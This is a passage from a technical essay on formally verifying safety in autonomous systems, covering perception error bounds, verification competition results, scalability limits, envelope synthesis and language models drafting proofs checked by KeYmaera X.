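For the stop-sign car, M could map a true distance d to all readings from d − e to d + e. The margin calculation above establishes correctness. Conformance requires the real camera's readings to stay in that range, so a missed sign violates it, because "no sign" is not in the range. The contract can also allow larger errors where accuracy matters less. For example, an allowance of 10 percent of the distance permits an error of 5 m at 50 m, where the car has plenty of room, but only 1.1 m at 11.41 m.

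Developers usually build contracts from recorded data. They can prove correctness mathematically, but they can check conformance only by testing. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that adjusts a contract using both the data and the safety requirement. The researchers applied it to an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through gates. The analysis gives the conditions under which each manoeuvre is safe, and can find conditions that might make it unsafe, such as a low sun. A developer can then test those unsafe conditions first, or keep the aircraft on the ground when they occur.

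During operation, the car has the reading but not the true distance, so it must use the contract in reverse. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) maps each perceived value to a bound on its error. Miao and colleagues similarly compute the set of states that could have produced a reading, and have the controller act on the riskiest of them. With e = 1 m and a reading of 12.41 m, the sign could be 11.41 to 13.41 m away, and the car acts as if the sign were 11.41 m away.

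They tested this on simulated cruise control with lane keeping, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, all 54 runs were safe. With trained vehicle and lane detectors, only the nine runs in clear weather were safe. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and lengthened those 33 runs by 2.8 percent on average. In the remaining 12, the true state lay outside the computed set at some point, so the contract's first condition failed and the theorem no longer applied.

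The reverse map came from a network trained on 5,000 pairs of states and readings in 20 kinds of weather. On test data, the set of states it computed included the true state 91.2 percent of the time. At that accuracy, with a camera taking 20 pictures a second, the set would miss the true state almost twice a second on average. Most misses need not cause an accident, but a proof that requires conformance in every cycle doesn't hold for this system. The experiment supports using contracts to reduce failures much more than it supports a guarantee.

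### Statistical bounds inside a system proof

If nobody can establish a bound on the perception error that always holds, a developer can try to find one that usually holds. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, leave the camera and the perception network out of the proof. They represent the reading as the true quantity plus an error, estimate a bound on the error from data, and compute which states the system can reach under any error within that bound.

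Conformal prediction, the statistical method they use, requires no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. In its simplest form, the developer runs the system N times, records the largest perception error in each run, and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. The bound for a failure probability α is the error in position (N+1)(1−α), rounded up. With 999 runs and α = 5 percent, this is the 950th error. The largest error in a new run stays within this bound with probability at least 95 percent if the new and recorded runs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

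Perception errors depend on where the system is, so a single bound would be too cautious in most places. Geng, Waite and colleagues therefore divide the state space into regions, each with its own bound, and share the 5 percent among them. Their larger example is a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using a laser scanner. Most of its large perception errors occur near the corner. For one division into nine regions, the computed sets stayed at least 20.95 cm from the walls for all 50 time steps, or five seconds. The perception errors stayed within their bounds in 97.5 percent of the test runs.

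This guarantee covers whole runs and accounts for how the errors affect the car's motion. However, it proves nothing about the remaining runs, up to one in 20, although many of them may be safe too. A stricter guarantee needs far more data because the formula gives a usable bound only if N is at least 1/α − 1. For a failure probability of one in a million, that means at least 999,999 recorded runs. Statistical tests of whole vehicles have the same problem.

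Geng, Waite and colleagues also studied Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car must gain momentum to climb a hill. They blurred the camera images, although the perception network had trained on images without that blur. The error bounds still held in about 95 percent of test runs, but the runs used to set the bounds had the same blur. The method can therefore work in conditions that the network never trained on, as long as somebody has measured the network's errors in those conditions.

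### Replacing the camera with a model

To keep the perception network in the proof, a developer needs a model of the images the network receives. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes a standard example that Katz and colleagues introduced in 2022. An aircraft taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the runway's centre line. A camera on its wing takes images, which the system reduces to 8 × 16 grey pixels. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from these pixels, and a simple rule sets the steering.

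Katz and colleagues trained a second network to generate such images. Its inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two random numbers that account for other variation. Connecting the generator to the perception network produces a combined network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. A verifier can bound the combined network's output over a range of positions and headings and then track the aircraft's motion. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes this network, but for the narrower problem of checking whether its output stays close to a set of linear approximations.

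Researchers disagree about the random inputs. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, consider them harmful because they have no physical meaning. The developer has to choose wide ranges for them, so the verifier must consider many images that the camera would never produce. The paper's generator creates exactly one image for each state, and its training gives more weight to the pixels that influence the controller. With a better way of dividing the starting states, the team reduced the undecided share of a pole-balancing task from 21.88 to 8.18 percent.

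A proof that assumes only one image per state can't cover changes in light or weather at the same position. Akinwande and colleagues therefore keep extra inputs but tie each to a physical quantity, such as lighting, with a stated range. They applied their method to a simulated car that must brake before hitting an obstacle. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and compared their results with those of an earlier method by Cai and colleagues.

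| Camera model | Verification method | Safe cells | Unsafe cells | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey images, random inputs | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grey images, random inputs | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour images, physical inputs | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

A cell is safe if every run from it stops in time, whatever images the camera model produces within the allowed ranges. It is unsafe if at least one starting state in it leads to a failure. All but three of the undecided colour cells had not yet been analysed. Verification has thus become practical for a small vision system whose loop includes both the perception network and the car's motion.

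How far this result applies to a real car depends on the camera model. Akinwande and colleagues measured how well each model preserves the structure of a scene, on a scale where 1 means identical images. The model with random inputs, for which they decided every cell, scored 0.449, while their colour model scored 0.823. The most complete proof therefore covers the less faithful camera model. For the colour images, they also replaced the benchmark's perception network with a smaller one of a different type, whose average distance error was more than twice as large.

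Even a score close to 1 would be an average over test images from a simulator. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their model to the camera it replaces. Geng, Li and colleagues train their generator on a more relevant measure, the difference between the controller's actions on real and generated images, but they also minimise an average. A proof would need a bound on the largest difference. If a developer could show that this difference never exceeds 0.5 m/s², for example, the model could include the bound as a disturbance to the car's acceleration.

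### Can the error bound be trusted?

The methods provide different guarantees, and each leaves something about perception that only data can support.

| Work | What the proof establishes | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt and colleagues | Every permitted action keeps the extracted positions safe | The detector finds every relevant object to within ε |
| Miao and colleagues | The corrected system keeps its invariant | The true state is always in the set computed from the reading |
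| Geng, Waite and colleagues | A run stays within the computed sets with at least 95% probability | New runs are exchangeable with the recorded ones |
| Geng, Li and colleagues | The system meets its requirement with the generated images | The controller acts on real images as it does on generated ones |
| Akinwande and colleagues | The same, for every image within the stated ranges | The camera model produces every image that matters |

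Optimists see this as the normal way to verify a machine. An aircraft designer relies on a measured bound on an airspeed sensor's error and proves the rest. The proof makes perception easier to test because it shows which errors matter. The stop-sign detector can confuse a bakery with a bank, or misjudge a distant sign by several metres, as long as it reports every sign by the time the car needs to brake.

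Pessimists reply that a camera's errors don't behave like an airspeed sensor's, and that the bound, which comes from recorded conditions, is untested in new ones. Miao and colleagues' results support this objection, since the detectors were safe only in clear weather and the contract failed in 12 scenarios even though its data included 20 kinds of weather.

A failure of the bound is also hard to notice during operation. Seshia and colleagues want a system to rely only on assumptions that it can monitor efficiently, but the stop-sign car has no true distance to compare its reading with. It can only check that successive readings are consistent. If the car travels 1 m between two readings and e is 1 m, the measured distance should fall by at most 3 m and rise by at most 1 m. Any larger change proves that at least one reading was off by more than e. The check can't catch a sign that the detector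 misses in every frame. A map of known signs or a different kind of sensor could reveal the missed sign, if it doesn't fail in the same conditions.

To find out which side is right about a particular detector, a developer would have to fix the bound first and then test it in conditions not used to set it, such as another city, season or camera. The test should count approaches to a sign rather than single images, because a low sun can spoil every image in an approach. A car that approaches at 10 m/s from 50 m away, taking 20 images a second, takes about 77 before it reaches 11.41 m. A detector that missed the sign in one image out of ten would practically never miss it in all 77 if the misses were independent. When the misses share a cause, the 77 images may provide little more evidence than a single image.

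The conditions in which the detector fails in such a test matter as much as the number of failures. If nearly all the failures occur in fog or against a low sun, and the car can recognise those conditions before it depends on the detector, the developer can exclude them and keep the proof for the rest. If the detector misses signs in ordinary daylight and nothing distinguishes those approaches from the others, a larger e won't help, and the developer needs another source of information about where the signs are.

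## Does verification keep up as networks and systems grow?

A larger detector may miss fewer stop signs, but it is harder to analyse, by an amount that depends on what the developer wants to prove. Four quantities drive this difficulty, and a tool that handles one of them well can fail on another.

- **Network size** matters because a verifier has to account for every neuron that can switch between active and inactive.
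- **The number of state variables** matters because combinations multiply. If a tool divides each variable's range into ten pieces, a car described by distance and speed gives 100 boxes, and a quadrotor with 12 state variables gives a trillion.
- **The length of time** matters to tools that follow the system cycle by cycle, since each cycle adds work and usually some over-approximation.
- **The complexity of the property** includes both the condition itself and the range of inputs over which it must hold.

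### What the complexity results rule out

No algorithm can decide for every hybrid program whether it can reach an unsafe state. Hybrid programs have assignments, tests and loops, and their variables can hold arbitrarily large numbers, which is enough to express any ordinary computer program. An algorithm that decided reachability for all of them could also decide whether any given computer program finishes, which Turing proved impossible in 1936.

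This result means that somebody may have to supply an invariant and that an automatic tool will sometimes give up or run forever, but it doesn't settle whether a particular car can be proved safe. VerSAILLE checks a network against an envelope already proved safe, so this difficulty arises earlier, in the envelope's own proof. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer point out that the remaining check is decidable for ReLU networks and for any network made of polynomial pieces. Their theorem also covers smooth functions such as the sigmoid, but they don't claim that an algorithm can always settle the check for those.

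Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) note in their yearly comparison of closed-loop tools, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is quick, but every known method of finding one takes exponential time in the hardest cases. Turning a logic puzzle into a network shows why. Suppose each input should be 0 or 1, for false or true, and the puzzle requires "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". The neuron ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂) outputs 1 if this requirement fails and 0 if it holds. For inputs between 0 and 1, the expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x−1) is zero only if x is exactly 0 or 1. Deciding whether some input makes all such expressions zero therefore also decides whether the puzzle has a solution.

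*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* includes 100 puzzles of this type, with up to 100 variables. Four tools solved them all within the time limit of about 100 seconds per puzzle, even though 100 variables have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of values. NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, and these puzzles were evidently not among them.

The third limit is the running time of quantifier elimination, a procedure that theorem provers such as KeYmaera X use to decide statements about polynomials over the real numbers. With the standard method, the worst-case running time grows like 2 to the power 2ⱽ for V variables. The stop-sign proof has seven variables (x, v, m, b, A, ε and t), which gives 2¹²⁸ steps if we take the formula literally, yet the actual proof takes half a page of school algebra. The worst-case bound is a reason to expect trouble as variables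 accumulate, but developers can't use it to predict whether a particular proof will succeed.

### Where 2^N comes from

Each ReLU is either active or inactive, so N of them have 2^N combinations of states. Within one combination, the whole network is a linear function, which a verifier can check easily. In the worst case, the verifier has to check all 2^N combinations.

The stop-sign network has two ReLUs and therefore four combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, but only three can occur. The first ReLU is inactive only below 12 m and the second is active only beyond 19 m, so the first is never inactive while the second is active. The collision-avoidance networks have 270 ReLUs, so the number of combinations has 82 digits. If all 270 were in one layer with three inputs, each would switch along a plane in three-dimensional space, and 270 planes divide that space into at most 3,280,726 regions.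 The real networks have six layers and can produce more regions, but having few inputs still rules out most of the combinations.

Curved conditions, such as the v² in the stop-sign invariant, add the cost of real arithmetic. A developer could describe the whole network to an arithmetic solver, with one variable for each ReLU and each input. For M comparisons in the property, N ReLUs and I inputs, Teuber and colleagues give these worst-case running times:

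- the whole network in the arithmetic solver: 2 to the power M + 2^(N+I)
- their procedure, Mosaic: 2 to the power M + N + 2^I.

Mosaic's arithmetic solver has only the inputs left as variables, so the running time is doubly exponential in the number of inputs rather than in the size of the network. For M = 112, N = 270 and I = 3, the exponent falls from more than 2²⁷³ to 390. A running time of 2³⁹⁰ would still be infeasible, but every actual check finished within six hours.

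Computation now grows fastest with the number of inputs, I. With eight inputs, 2^I is 256, slightly less than the contribution of the 270 ReLUs. With 12 inputs it is 4,096, and with the 128 pixels of the runway images it is 2¹²⁸. Mosaic therefore suits controllers that receive a few measurements and is a poor fit for networks that receive images.

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify, because a neuron adds difficulty only if the verifier can't tell whether it is active. The VNN-COMP benchmark ReLUSplitter rewrites networks so that they compute the same outputs but have more of these uncertain neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove. Training can make verification easier. Sasaki and colleagues compare two navigation controllers of identical size. The tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify the one with ordinary training and 2.3 seconds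 to verify the one trained on whole sets of states.

Widening a network can make it much harder to verify or have almost no effect. For another VNN-COMP 2026 benchmark, the organisers ran preliminary tests comparing image classifiers with wider versions of the same networks. Among networks trained to tolerate pixel changes of 2/255, the share of checks that timed out rose from 6.6 percent to 14.3 percent with the wider version. Among those trained to tolerate changes of 8/255, it was 1.3 percent at both widths.

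### The largest proofs so far

| Source | Network | Range covered | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teuber and colleagues, 2024 | Aircraft collision avoidance, 270 ReLUs | Full input range, other aircraft in level flight | Unlimited | 2 of 8 networks proved safe |
| VNN-COMP 2026 | Safety certificates for control tasks, 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, 2 to 6 state variables | Whole bounded state space | Unlimited | 6 of 12 proved, 6 refuted |
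| Sasaki and colleagues, 2026 | Quadrotor controller, 192 hidden neurons, 12 state variables | Starting positions and velocities within 0.4 of zero | 5 s | Proved to reach its target altitude |
| VNN-COMP 2026 | Two small vision transformers, 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | Changes of up to 1/255 per pixel | One image | 123 of 200 checks proved by α,β-CROWN |
| VNN-COMP 2026 | VGG16 image classifier, 138 million parameters | Small changes to one or more of 150,528 input values | One image | 18 of 18 checks proved by α,β-CROWN |

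The largest network in the table has the narrowest guarantee. α,β-CROWN proved that its label stays the same in 18 cases, each consisting of a photograph and a set of allowed changes. Teuber and colleagues described the same trade-off between network size and coverage in 2024. Local robustness checks had handled networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, but only over tiny fractions of the input space. Proofs over a full input range had handled 100 ReLUs in networks that weren't controllers, and earlier proofs covering unlimited time had handled controllers with 30.

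The transformers in the table receive each image as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. If each number may change by up to 1/255 in either direction, the allowed images make up less than 10^-6000 of the input space.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 checks on the transformer benchmark. But the people who proposed the benchmark had removed most cases with counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose a verifier's mistakes. ACT gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other benchmarks, so 123 is the safer figure.

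Results were worse for three networks that classify German traffic signs and have 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters. No tool proved robustness in any of the 45 checks, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36.

Verification tools have improved greatly on networks of a fixed size. A set of 186 checks on aircraft collision-avoidance networks originally took from seconds to days each, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per check. The verification competition has also broadened. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 benchmarks in the regular track, and the 2026 edition had 24. But no network in the 2026 competition is larger than VGG16, which became a benchmark in 2022.

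### Why closed loops stay small

ARCH-COMP's controllers have at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Verification takes seconds on the easiest problems. For example, all four tools proved in at most 3.2 seconds that a car with cruise control keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead suddenly slows. The problems that some or all of the tools fail to solve are hard for reasons other than network size.

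The quadrotor shows how a large number of state variables affects verification. CORA verified it in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting states into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers shrank the starting range of each of the six uncertain variables to a hundredth of its width, leaving a trillionth of the original volume.

A cart that balances a pole is hard to verify because its controller makes 500 decisions, one every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, and a tool has to carry its over-approximation of the reachable states through all of them. CORA did this from a starting set 40 percent as wide as required in each of four dimensions, or 2.6 percent of the required volume.

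For the docking spacecraft, Sasaki and colleagues blame the property. The plant and controller are fairly simple, but the speed limit depends on the distance to the target:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance

The spacecraft can start 99 m from the target, where the speed limit is 0.403 m/s, with a speed of up to 0.396 m/s. The margin is therefore only 7 mm/s, and even a slight over-approximation can exceed it. JuliaReach proved the property when its developers halved the range of starting velocities, which raises the smallest margin to about 0.2 m/s. No tool in the 2026 comparison proved it for the full starting set.

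Progress on these problems has slowed. The *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) described better verification results than the year before and speed-ups of up to a factor of ten. In 2026 the tools faced the same 12 problems as in 2025 and solved essentially the same ones. The most notable gains came from a rewrite of JuliaReach's software libraries, which cut one double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14. Sasaki and colleagues call for larger networks and richer plants in future editions, so the current problems may understate what the tools can do, although they provide no evidence that the tools can do more.

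### The distance to robot foundation models

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, has about 7 billion parameters, and π0, which the company Physical Intelligence introduced the same year, has about 3.3 billion.

OpenVLA is about 50 times the size of VGG16. Faster hardware might eventually handle the difference in size, but the architecture is a further obstacle. VGG16 is a convolutional network, while these robot models are built on transformers, which combine their inputs in more complicated ways. OpenVLA has about 90,000 times as many parameters as the larger transformer in the table, on which the tools left many checks undecided. For safety over the full input range and for unlimited time, the better comparison is with the collision-avoidance networks. They have about 11,000 parameters each, and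 OpenVLA is more than 600,000 times larger than any one of them.

Even these ratios leave out the specification problem described for the stop-sign detector. That problem is harder here because the property would also have to relate written instructions to objects in the room.

### Ways around the limits

Abstraction replaces a complicated component with a simpler one that allows everything the original can do. A developer can approximate a neural-network controller by a set of linear functions, each with an error margin, and analyse the plant using these in place of the network. A network verifier then has to confirm that the network's output stays within the margins. In VNN-COMP 2026, most of the leading tools settled all 60 such checks for the aircraft-taxiing network, which has 203,000 parameters but only four inputs. One check failed, so the margin there was too small. Widening it would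 make the abstraction valid, but the plant analysis would then have to cover more behaviour and might become inconclusive.

Decomposition splits one large proof into several small ones. If a tool divides each variable's range into ten pieces, two separate six-variable systems require two million boxes in total, compared with a trillion for a joint 12-variable system. Each small proof must include its assumptions about the other parts. For example, a car's tyres share their grip between braking and steering. If they can supply 6 m/s² in total, a braking proof based on 5 m/s² is valid only while sideways acceleration stays below 3.3 m/s², and the steering proof must show that it does.

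Input quantization rounds each input to a grid, which leaves a finite number of cases. The stop-sign car could round its distance down to a multiple of 10 cm and its speed up to a multiple of 0.1 m/s. Both roundings are cautious, so an action allowed for the rounded values is also safe for the true ones. For distances up to 50 m and speeds up to 20 m/s, this gives 100,000 pairs. The developer can run the network on every pair and compare its output with the envelope. At 10 milliseconds per run, the check takes about 17 minutes. For a larger network, the total time grows only in proportion to the time per run.

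Teuber and colleagues object that methods that round a controller's inputs analyse a surrogate instead of the original system. This is true if the developer rounds only for the proof, but if the car also rounds its inputs while driving, the surrogate and the real controller are the same. The number of inputs is the more serious limit. With 1,000 values per input, three inputs give a billion cases and 12 give 10³⁶.

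Faster bound propagation has produced most of the recent gains. Li and colleagues explain that older methods based on general-purpose solvers make little use of graphics processors. α,β-CROWN, which relies on these processors, won the 2026 competition by settling 3,164 of 3,373 checks in the regular track. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool, settled 3,108.

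Parallel hardware alone doesn't remove the exponential growth. Each uncertain ReLU can double the number of pieces, so handling 10,000 pieces at once makes room for about 13 more uncertain ReLUs (2¹³ is 8,192). Tighter bounds help more, because they can eliminate a large region before the verifier has to split it. VerSAILLE could also benefit from these advances, because Mosaic can in principle use any complete verifier for linear conditions. VerSAILLE's implementation relies on nnenum, which ran without a graphics processor in 2026 and came eleventh of 13.

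### What still limits a guard

A guard's proof involves neither the agent's weights nor a time limit, so it avoids two of the four quantities. The claim that the effort to verify a guard doesn't depend on the agent's size is therefore correct, although network size can matter again if the guard relies on a large perception network.

The number of state variables still limits the guard, because somebody has to find and prove an envelope over all the variables that matter for safety. A more complex property makes this harder. The game used to compute the water tank's shield has 602 states. Three separate tanks need three such games, but if the tanks share a pipe that can fill only one at a time, a game that tracks them all has about 218 million combined states.

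Whether a guard can be split up this way depends on its fallback. A car behind ten others in the same lane can apply the two-car envelope to each of them, because braking is the safe response to all ten. The amount of checking grows in proportion to the number of cars. If there is also a car close behind, braking is no longer the safe response to every car, so the developer needs one proof that covers both directions.

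A more capable agent therefore makes the guard harder to build only if the guard has to track more of the world. A robot arm with seven joints has 14 state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint. Ten loose objects on a table add 60 more for their positions and orientations alone. To guarantee that the arm can stop before it reaches a person, the developer may need to model little more than a distance, a speed and a braking limit, much as for the stop-sign car. That guard could work with a robot model of any size. A guarantee that the robot never knocks a glass off the table would require modeling the glass, everything that might push it, and how each object slides or tips.

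## Can proofs be made, checked and renewed as agents change?

Even with a good model of the glass and the table, somebody would still have to find the robot's envelope and prove it safe. The dL analysis of ACAS X, which Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) describe in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, gives an idea of the work involved. They worked closely with the system's developers. ACAS X took its advice from a score table that combined two smaller tables, with about 700,000 and 38 million grid points. For each advisory, the team first worked out the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows it avoids a near collision. They proved these safe regions correct in KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X. Then they compared the regions with the advisories in the table and sent the counterexamples to the developers.

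Defining the safe regions took insight as well as time. The natural definition requires the other aircraft to be far enough away at every future moment. This is convenient for the proof, but nobody can check "every future moment" separately for millions of table entries. Algorithms can remove such phrases from a formula, but their output is often huge and hard to interpret. Jeannin and colleagues instead drew the aircraft's path, worked out the region's boundary by hand from parabolas and straight lines, and proved that this description is equivalent to the original definition.

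The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, recommended a $200,000 grant to Platzer to make such proofs easier. According to the project description in Kumar (2016), *AI Researcher Andre Platzer*, the effort spent on ACAS X was "non-negligible" but worthwhile for a system of worldwide importance. The maker of a warehouse robot may not be able to justify that much effort. The grant supported proof procedures that replace one part of a large formula with an equivalent part without reworking the rest. A later project, described in *Research Projects of André Platzer*, aims to find invariants automatically so that novices can verify systems too.

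### Filling in the blanks of an envelope

Engineers usually know what a machine can do and what must never happen. They find it much harder to say exactly when each action is safe. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023), in *CESAR*, present an algorithm that works out these conditions. The developer writes a hybrid program with blanks. For the stop-sign car, it would look like this:

```
assumptions ∧ [blank 1]  →
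[ { { ?[blank 2]; a := −b  ∪  ?[blank 3]; a := A };
    motion for at most ε seconds
  }* ]  x ≤ m
```

The first blank is the invariant and the other two are the guards for braking and accelerating. Filling every blank with "false" would be safe but useless, so CESAR looks for conditions that allow as much as possible and always leave at least one action available. It proceeds as follows:

1. It treats the problem as a game. The controller chooses an action, and the environment decides how long to wait before the next choice and how often the cycle repeats. The best possible invariant contains every state from which the controller can stay safe forever, but the unlimited repetition makes it hard to compute directly.
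2. It restricts the controller to one action forever, such as braking. Giving the same braking command again and again has the same effect as giving it once and letting the car move for an unlimited time, so the loop disappears. The restriction can only make the game harder for the controller, so any state that is safe with it is also safe without it.
3. It solves the simpler game. Braking forever keeps the car behind the sign if v²/2b ≤ m − x, which fills the first blank.
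4. For each action, it computes the states from which one cycle leads back into the invariant. Braking is always allowed. For acceleration, the result is the guard derived by hand for the stop-sign car.
5. If one action isn't enough, it lets the controller switch once, then twice, and so on, up to a limit that the developer sets.

The last step is needed for a robot that is driving down a corridor towards a dead end and must turn into a side corridor on the way. If it drives straight on, it hits the end wall, and if it turns too early, it hits the side wall. One switch from driving straight to turning is enough if the robot can make it while passing the opening. The opening must therefore be wider than the distance the robot travels between decisions, which is 0.5 m at 1 m/s with a decision every 0.5 s. CESAR derives this condition as part of the invariant.

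Kabra and colleagues tested CESAR on eight problems. It filled in the blanks in 14 to 49 seconds, and KeYmaera X then proved each result correct in 8 to 44 seconds. For six of the problems, they also showed that no invariant allows more. The other two, a parachute jump and a robot on a curved path, have differential equations without convenient solutions, so CESAR had to approximate. The main obstacle to larger problems is quantifier elimination. Simplifying the formulas between steps cut the time for one problem from more than 20 minutes to 26 seconds.

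CESAR's successor, *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis*, also handles goals the machine must reach and any combination of goals and safety requirements. It still needs a good guess at an invariant for loops and difficult equations. When researchers later ran the tool on five harder problems without heuristics written for each one, it solved none.

### Language models as proof writers

Those five problems come from *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-5 to write proofs for KeYmaera X. GPT-5 first describes the problem in words and then proposes a proof script. If KeYmaera X rejects the script, GPT-5 summarises what went wrong and tries again. This procedure proved all five problems, while KeYmaera X's own automation proved none. When GPT-5 received the full record of failed attempts instead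 of a summary, it proved only two.

They also used GPT-5 to synthesise envelopes. A program works backwards through the hybrid game and computes the easy conditions. GPT-5 guesses the rest, and a solver or KeYmaera X checks each guess. If a check fails, GPT-5 decides whether to attempt a more detailed proof or go back and replace an earlier guess. The method succeeded on four of the five problems.

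| Problem | Cost to first proof | Time to first proof | Cost of envelope | Time for envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coolant in a nuclear plant | $6.90 | 47 min | budget of $10 used up | 84 min |
| Train with air brakes | $7.00 | 44 min | $5.50 | 41 min |
| Predator and prey populations | $15.60 | 121 min | $2.80 | 24 min |
| Chemical reaction | $2.00 | 17 min | $0.70 | 7 min |
| Van der Pol oscillator | $3.30 | 27 min | $0.70 | 6 min |

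The costs cover four parallel attempts, except for the populations, where the first four attempts used up their $12 budget and a second round produced the proof. Kabra and colleagues report, as an anecdote, that a human expert had needed three days for the coolant proof. If these figures are typical, a proof now costs much less than the engineer's time to read the model.

Five problems are too few to show that they are typical, and the researchers who chose them also used them to justify the procedure's design. A problem counts as a success if any of up to eight attempts works, so a single attempt may often fail. Larger proofs may also be harder for such methods. *HybridProver* (2025) reports that its method, which uses a language model to draft and refine proofs, becomes inefficient as the number of subgoals grows, and that training on existing proofs may bias the method towards familiar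 patterns.

### What the checker catches

Language models make mistakes, but here a mistake usually costs only time. The population problem shows why. A forest department must keep x prey and y predators above minimum numbers, and it can add animals only at unpredictable intervals. The populations follow

x' = ax − bxy and y' = dxy − gy

where a, b, d and g are positive constants specific to this problem. If x = g/d and y = a/b, both rates of change are zero. The department can therefore add exactly enough animals to reach these numbers, and the populations then stay there however long the next interval lasts. This works only if neither population starts above its target and both targets are above the minimum.

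This strategy takes some insight to find but is routine to check. GPT-5's 49-line script gives the invariant, the number of animals to add and the proof rule for each step, and KeYmaera X applies the rules one by one. If the number of animals had been wrong, a step would have failed and there would have been no proof. The check doesn't depend on how GPT-5 found the strategy, just as a guard's check of an action doesn't depend on why the agent chose it.

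The checker doesn't verify that the formula describes the right problem. Suppose someone writing the stop-sign model types `t < 0` instead of `t ≤ ε` as the limit on the motion. The clock starts at 0, so the condition is false from the beginning and the modeled car never moves. It therefore never passes the sign, even if the guard allows full acceleration everywhere. KeYmaera X would rightly accept a proof of this formula, but the proof wouldn't show that any real car is safe.

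Language models make errors of this kind when they write the physics themselves. In *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2025) gave three OpenAI models 20 problems based on undergraduate physics and asked them to write each as a formula in differential game logic, which extends dL to games. The best model, o3, succeeded on 70 percent of the problems in the best of five attempts. On the other six, its best formula might have been correct but was too complicated to check automatically. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 45 percent and GPT-4o on 20 percent.

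One of their examples asks for the average speed of a point that covers the first half of its route at one speed and the rest at two others. A plausible formula for this motion was true for every average speed, because it let each stage last zero seconds, so that the point never moved and any average fitted. The researchers noticed because they had the textbook answer to compare with what the formula implied. After they corrected one line, the formula still disagreed with the textbook, this time because the textbook had left out assumptions such as a positive distance.

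A developer has no textbook answer to check a new car's model against, but can compare the model's predictions with measurements from test drives, as a model monitor does, and can test whether the model allows ordinary events such as driving off and stopping. The second test would have exposed the motionless car at once. A result can also be correct without being what the user wanted. When the 2026 experiment left out the initial planning step, it produced verified envelopes for three of the five problems, but one of them followed a different strategy from the one the researchers had asked for.

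The 2025 paper suggests that autonomous systems could one day use camera and sensor data to write formal models of unfamiliar situations as they meet them. That would help with hazards that developers forget, such as the swerving cyclist. But nobody would have time to read such a model before the car relied on it, and any perception errors in the model would carry over into the proof. I would trust these models only to make the car more cautious. If a new model can only add to the actions the original guard forbids, an error in it can't override that guard, as long as a safe fallback always remains available.

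### Trust in the tools

Trusting a proof also means trusting the program that checks it. Mitsch objects that closed-loop verification tools require users to trust a large amount of code, since an error almost anywhere in it could produce a false claim of safety. Theorem provers such as KeYmaera X are designed to limit the critical code to a small core that applies the logic's rules. Proof procedures of any size, including those from a language model, can apply the rules only through this core. The population script still calls Z3, a separate arithmetic solver, 14 times, so anyone who relies on the proof also relies on Z3.

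A bug that makes a verifier reject correct proofs wastes time but doesn't compromise safety. For example, GPT-5's script contains several steps that introduce the statement 1 = 1, only because a bug in KeYmaera X otherwise blocks a valid rule in certain situations. Bugs that make a verifier accept incorrect proofs are dangerous. ACT's ten incorrect or unsupported answers in the 2026 network competition show that verifiers can report results they have not established.

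Anyone can check a counterexample from a network verifier by running the network on that input and looking at the output. A single run can't confirm that no counterexample exists, so a verifier that reports this has to supply a certificate. For the tiny stop-sign network, the certificate could be the split at 19 m together with the bounds for each ReLU on either side. A short program could then confirm that the two pieces cover the whole range and that the bounds are correct, however the verifier found them. For dL, Fulton and Platzer developed a logic that records a proof as an object that can be checked independently, as part of the work that Kumar describes.

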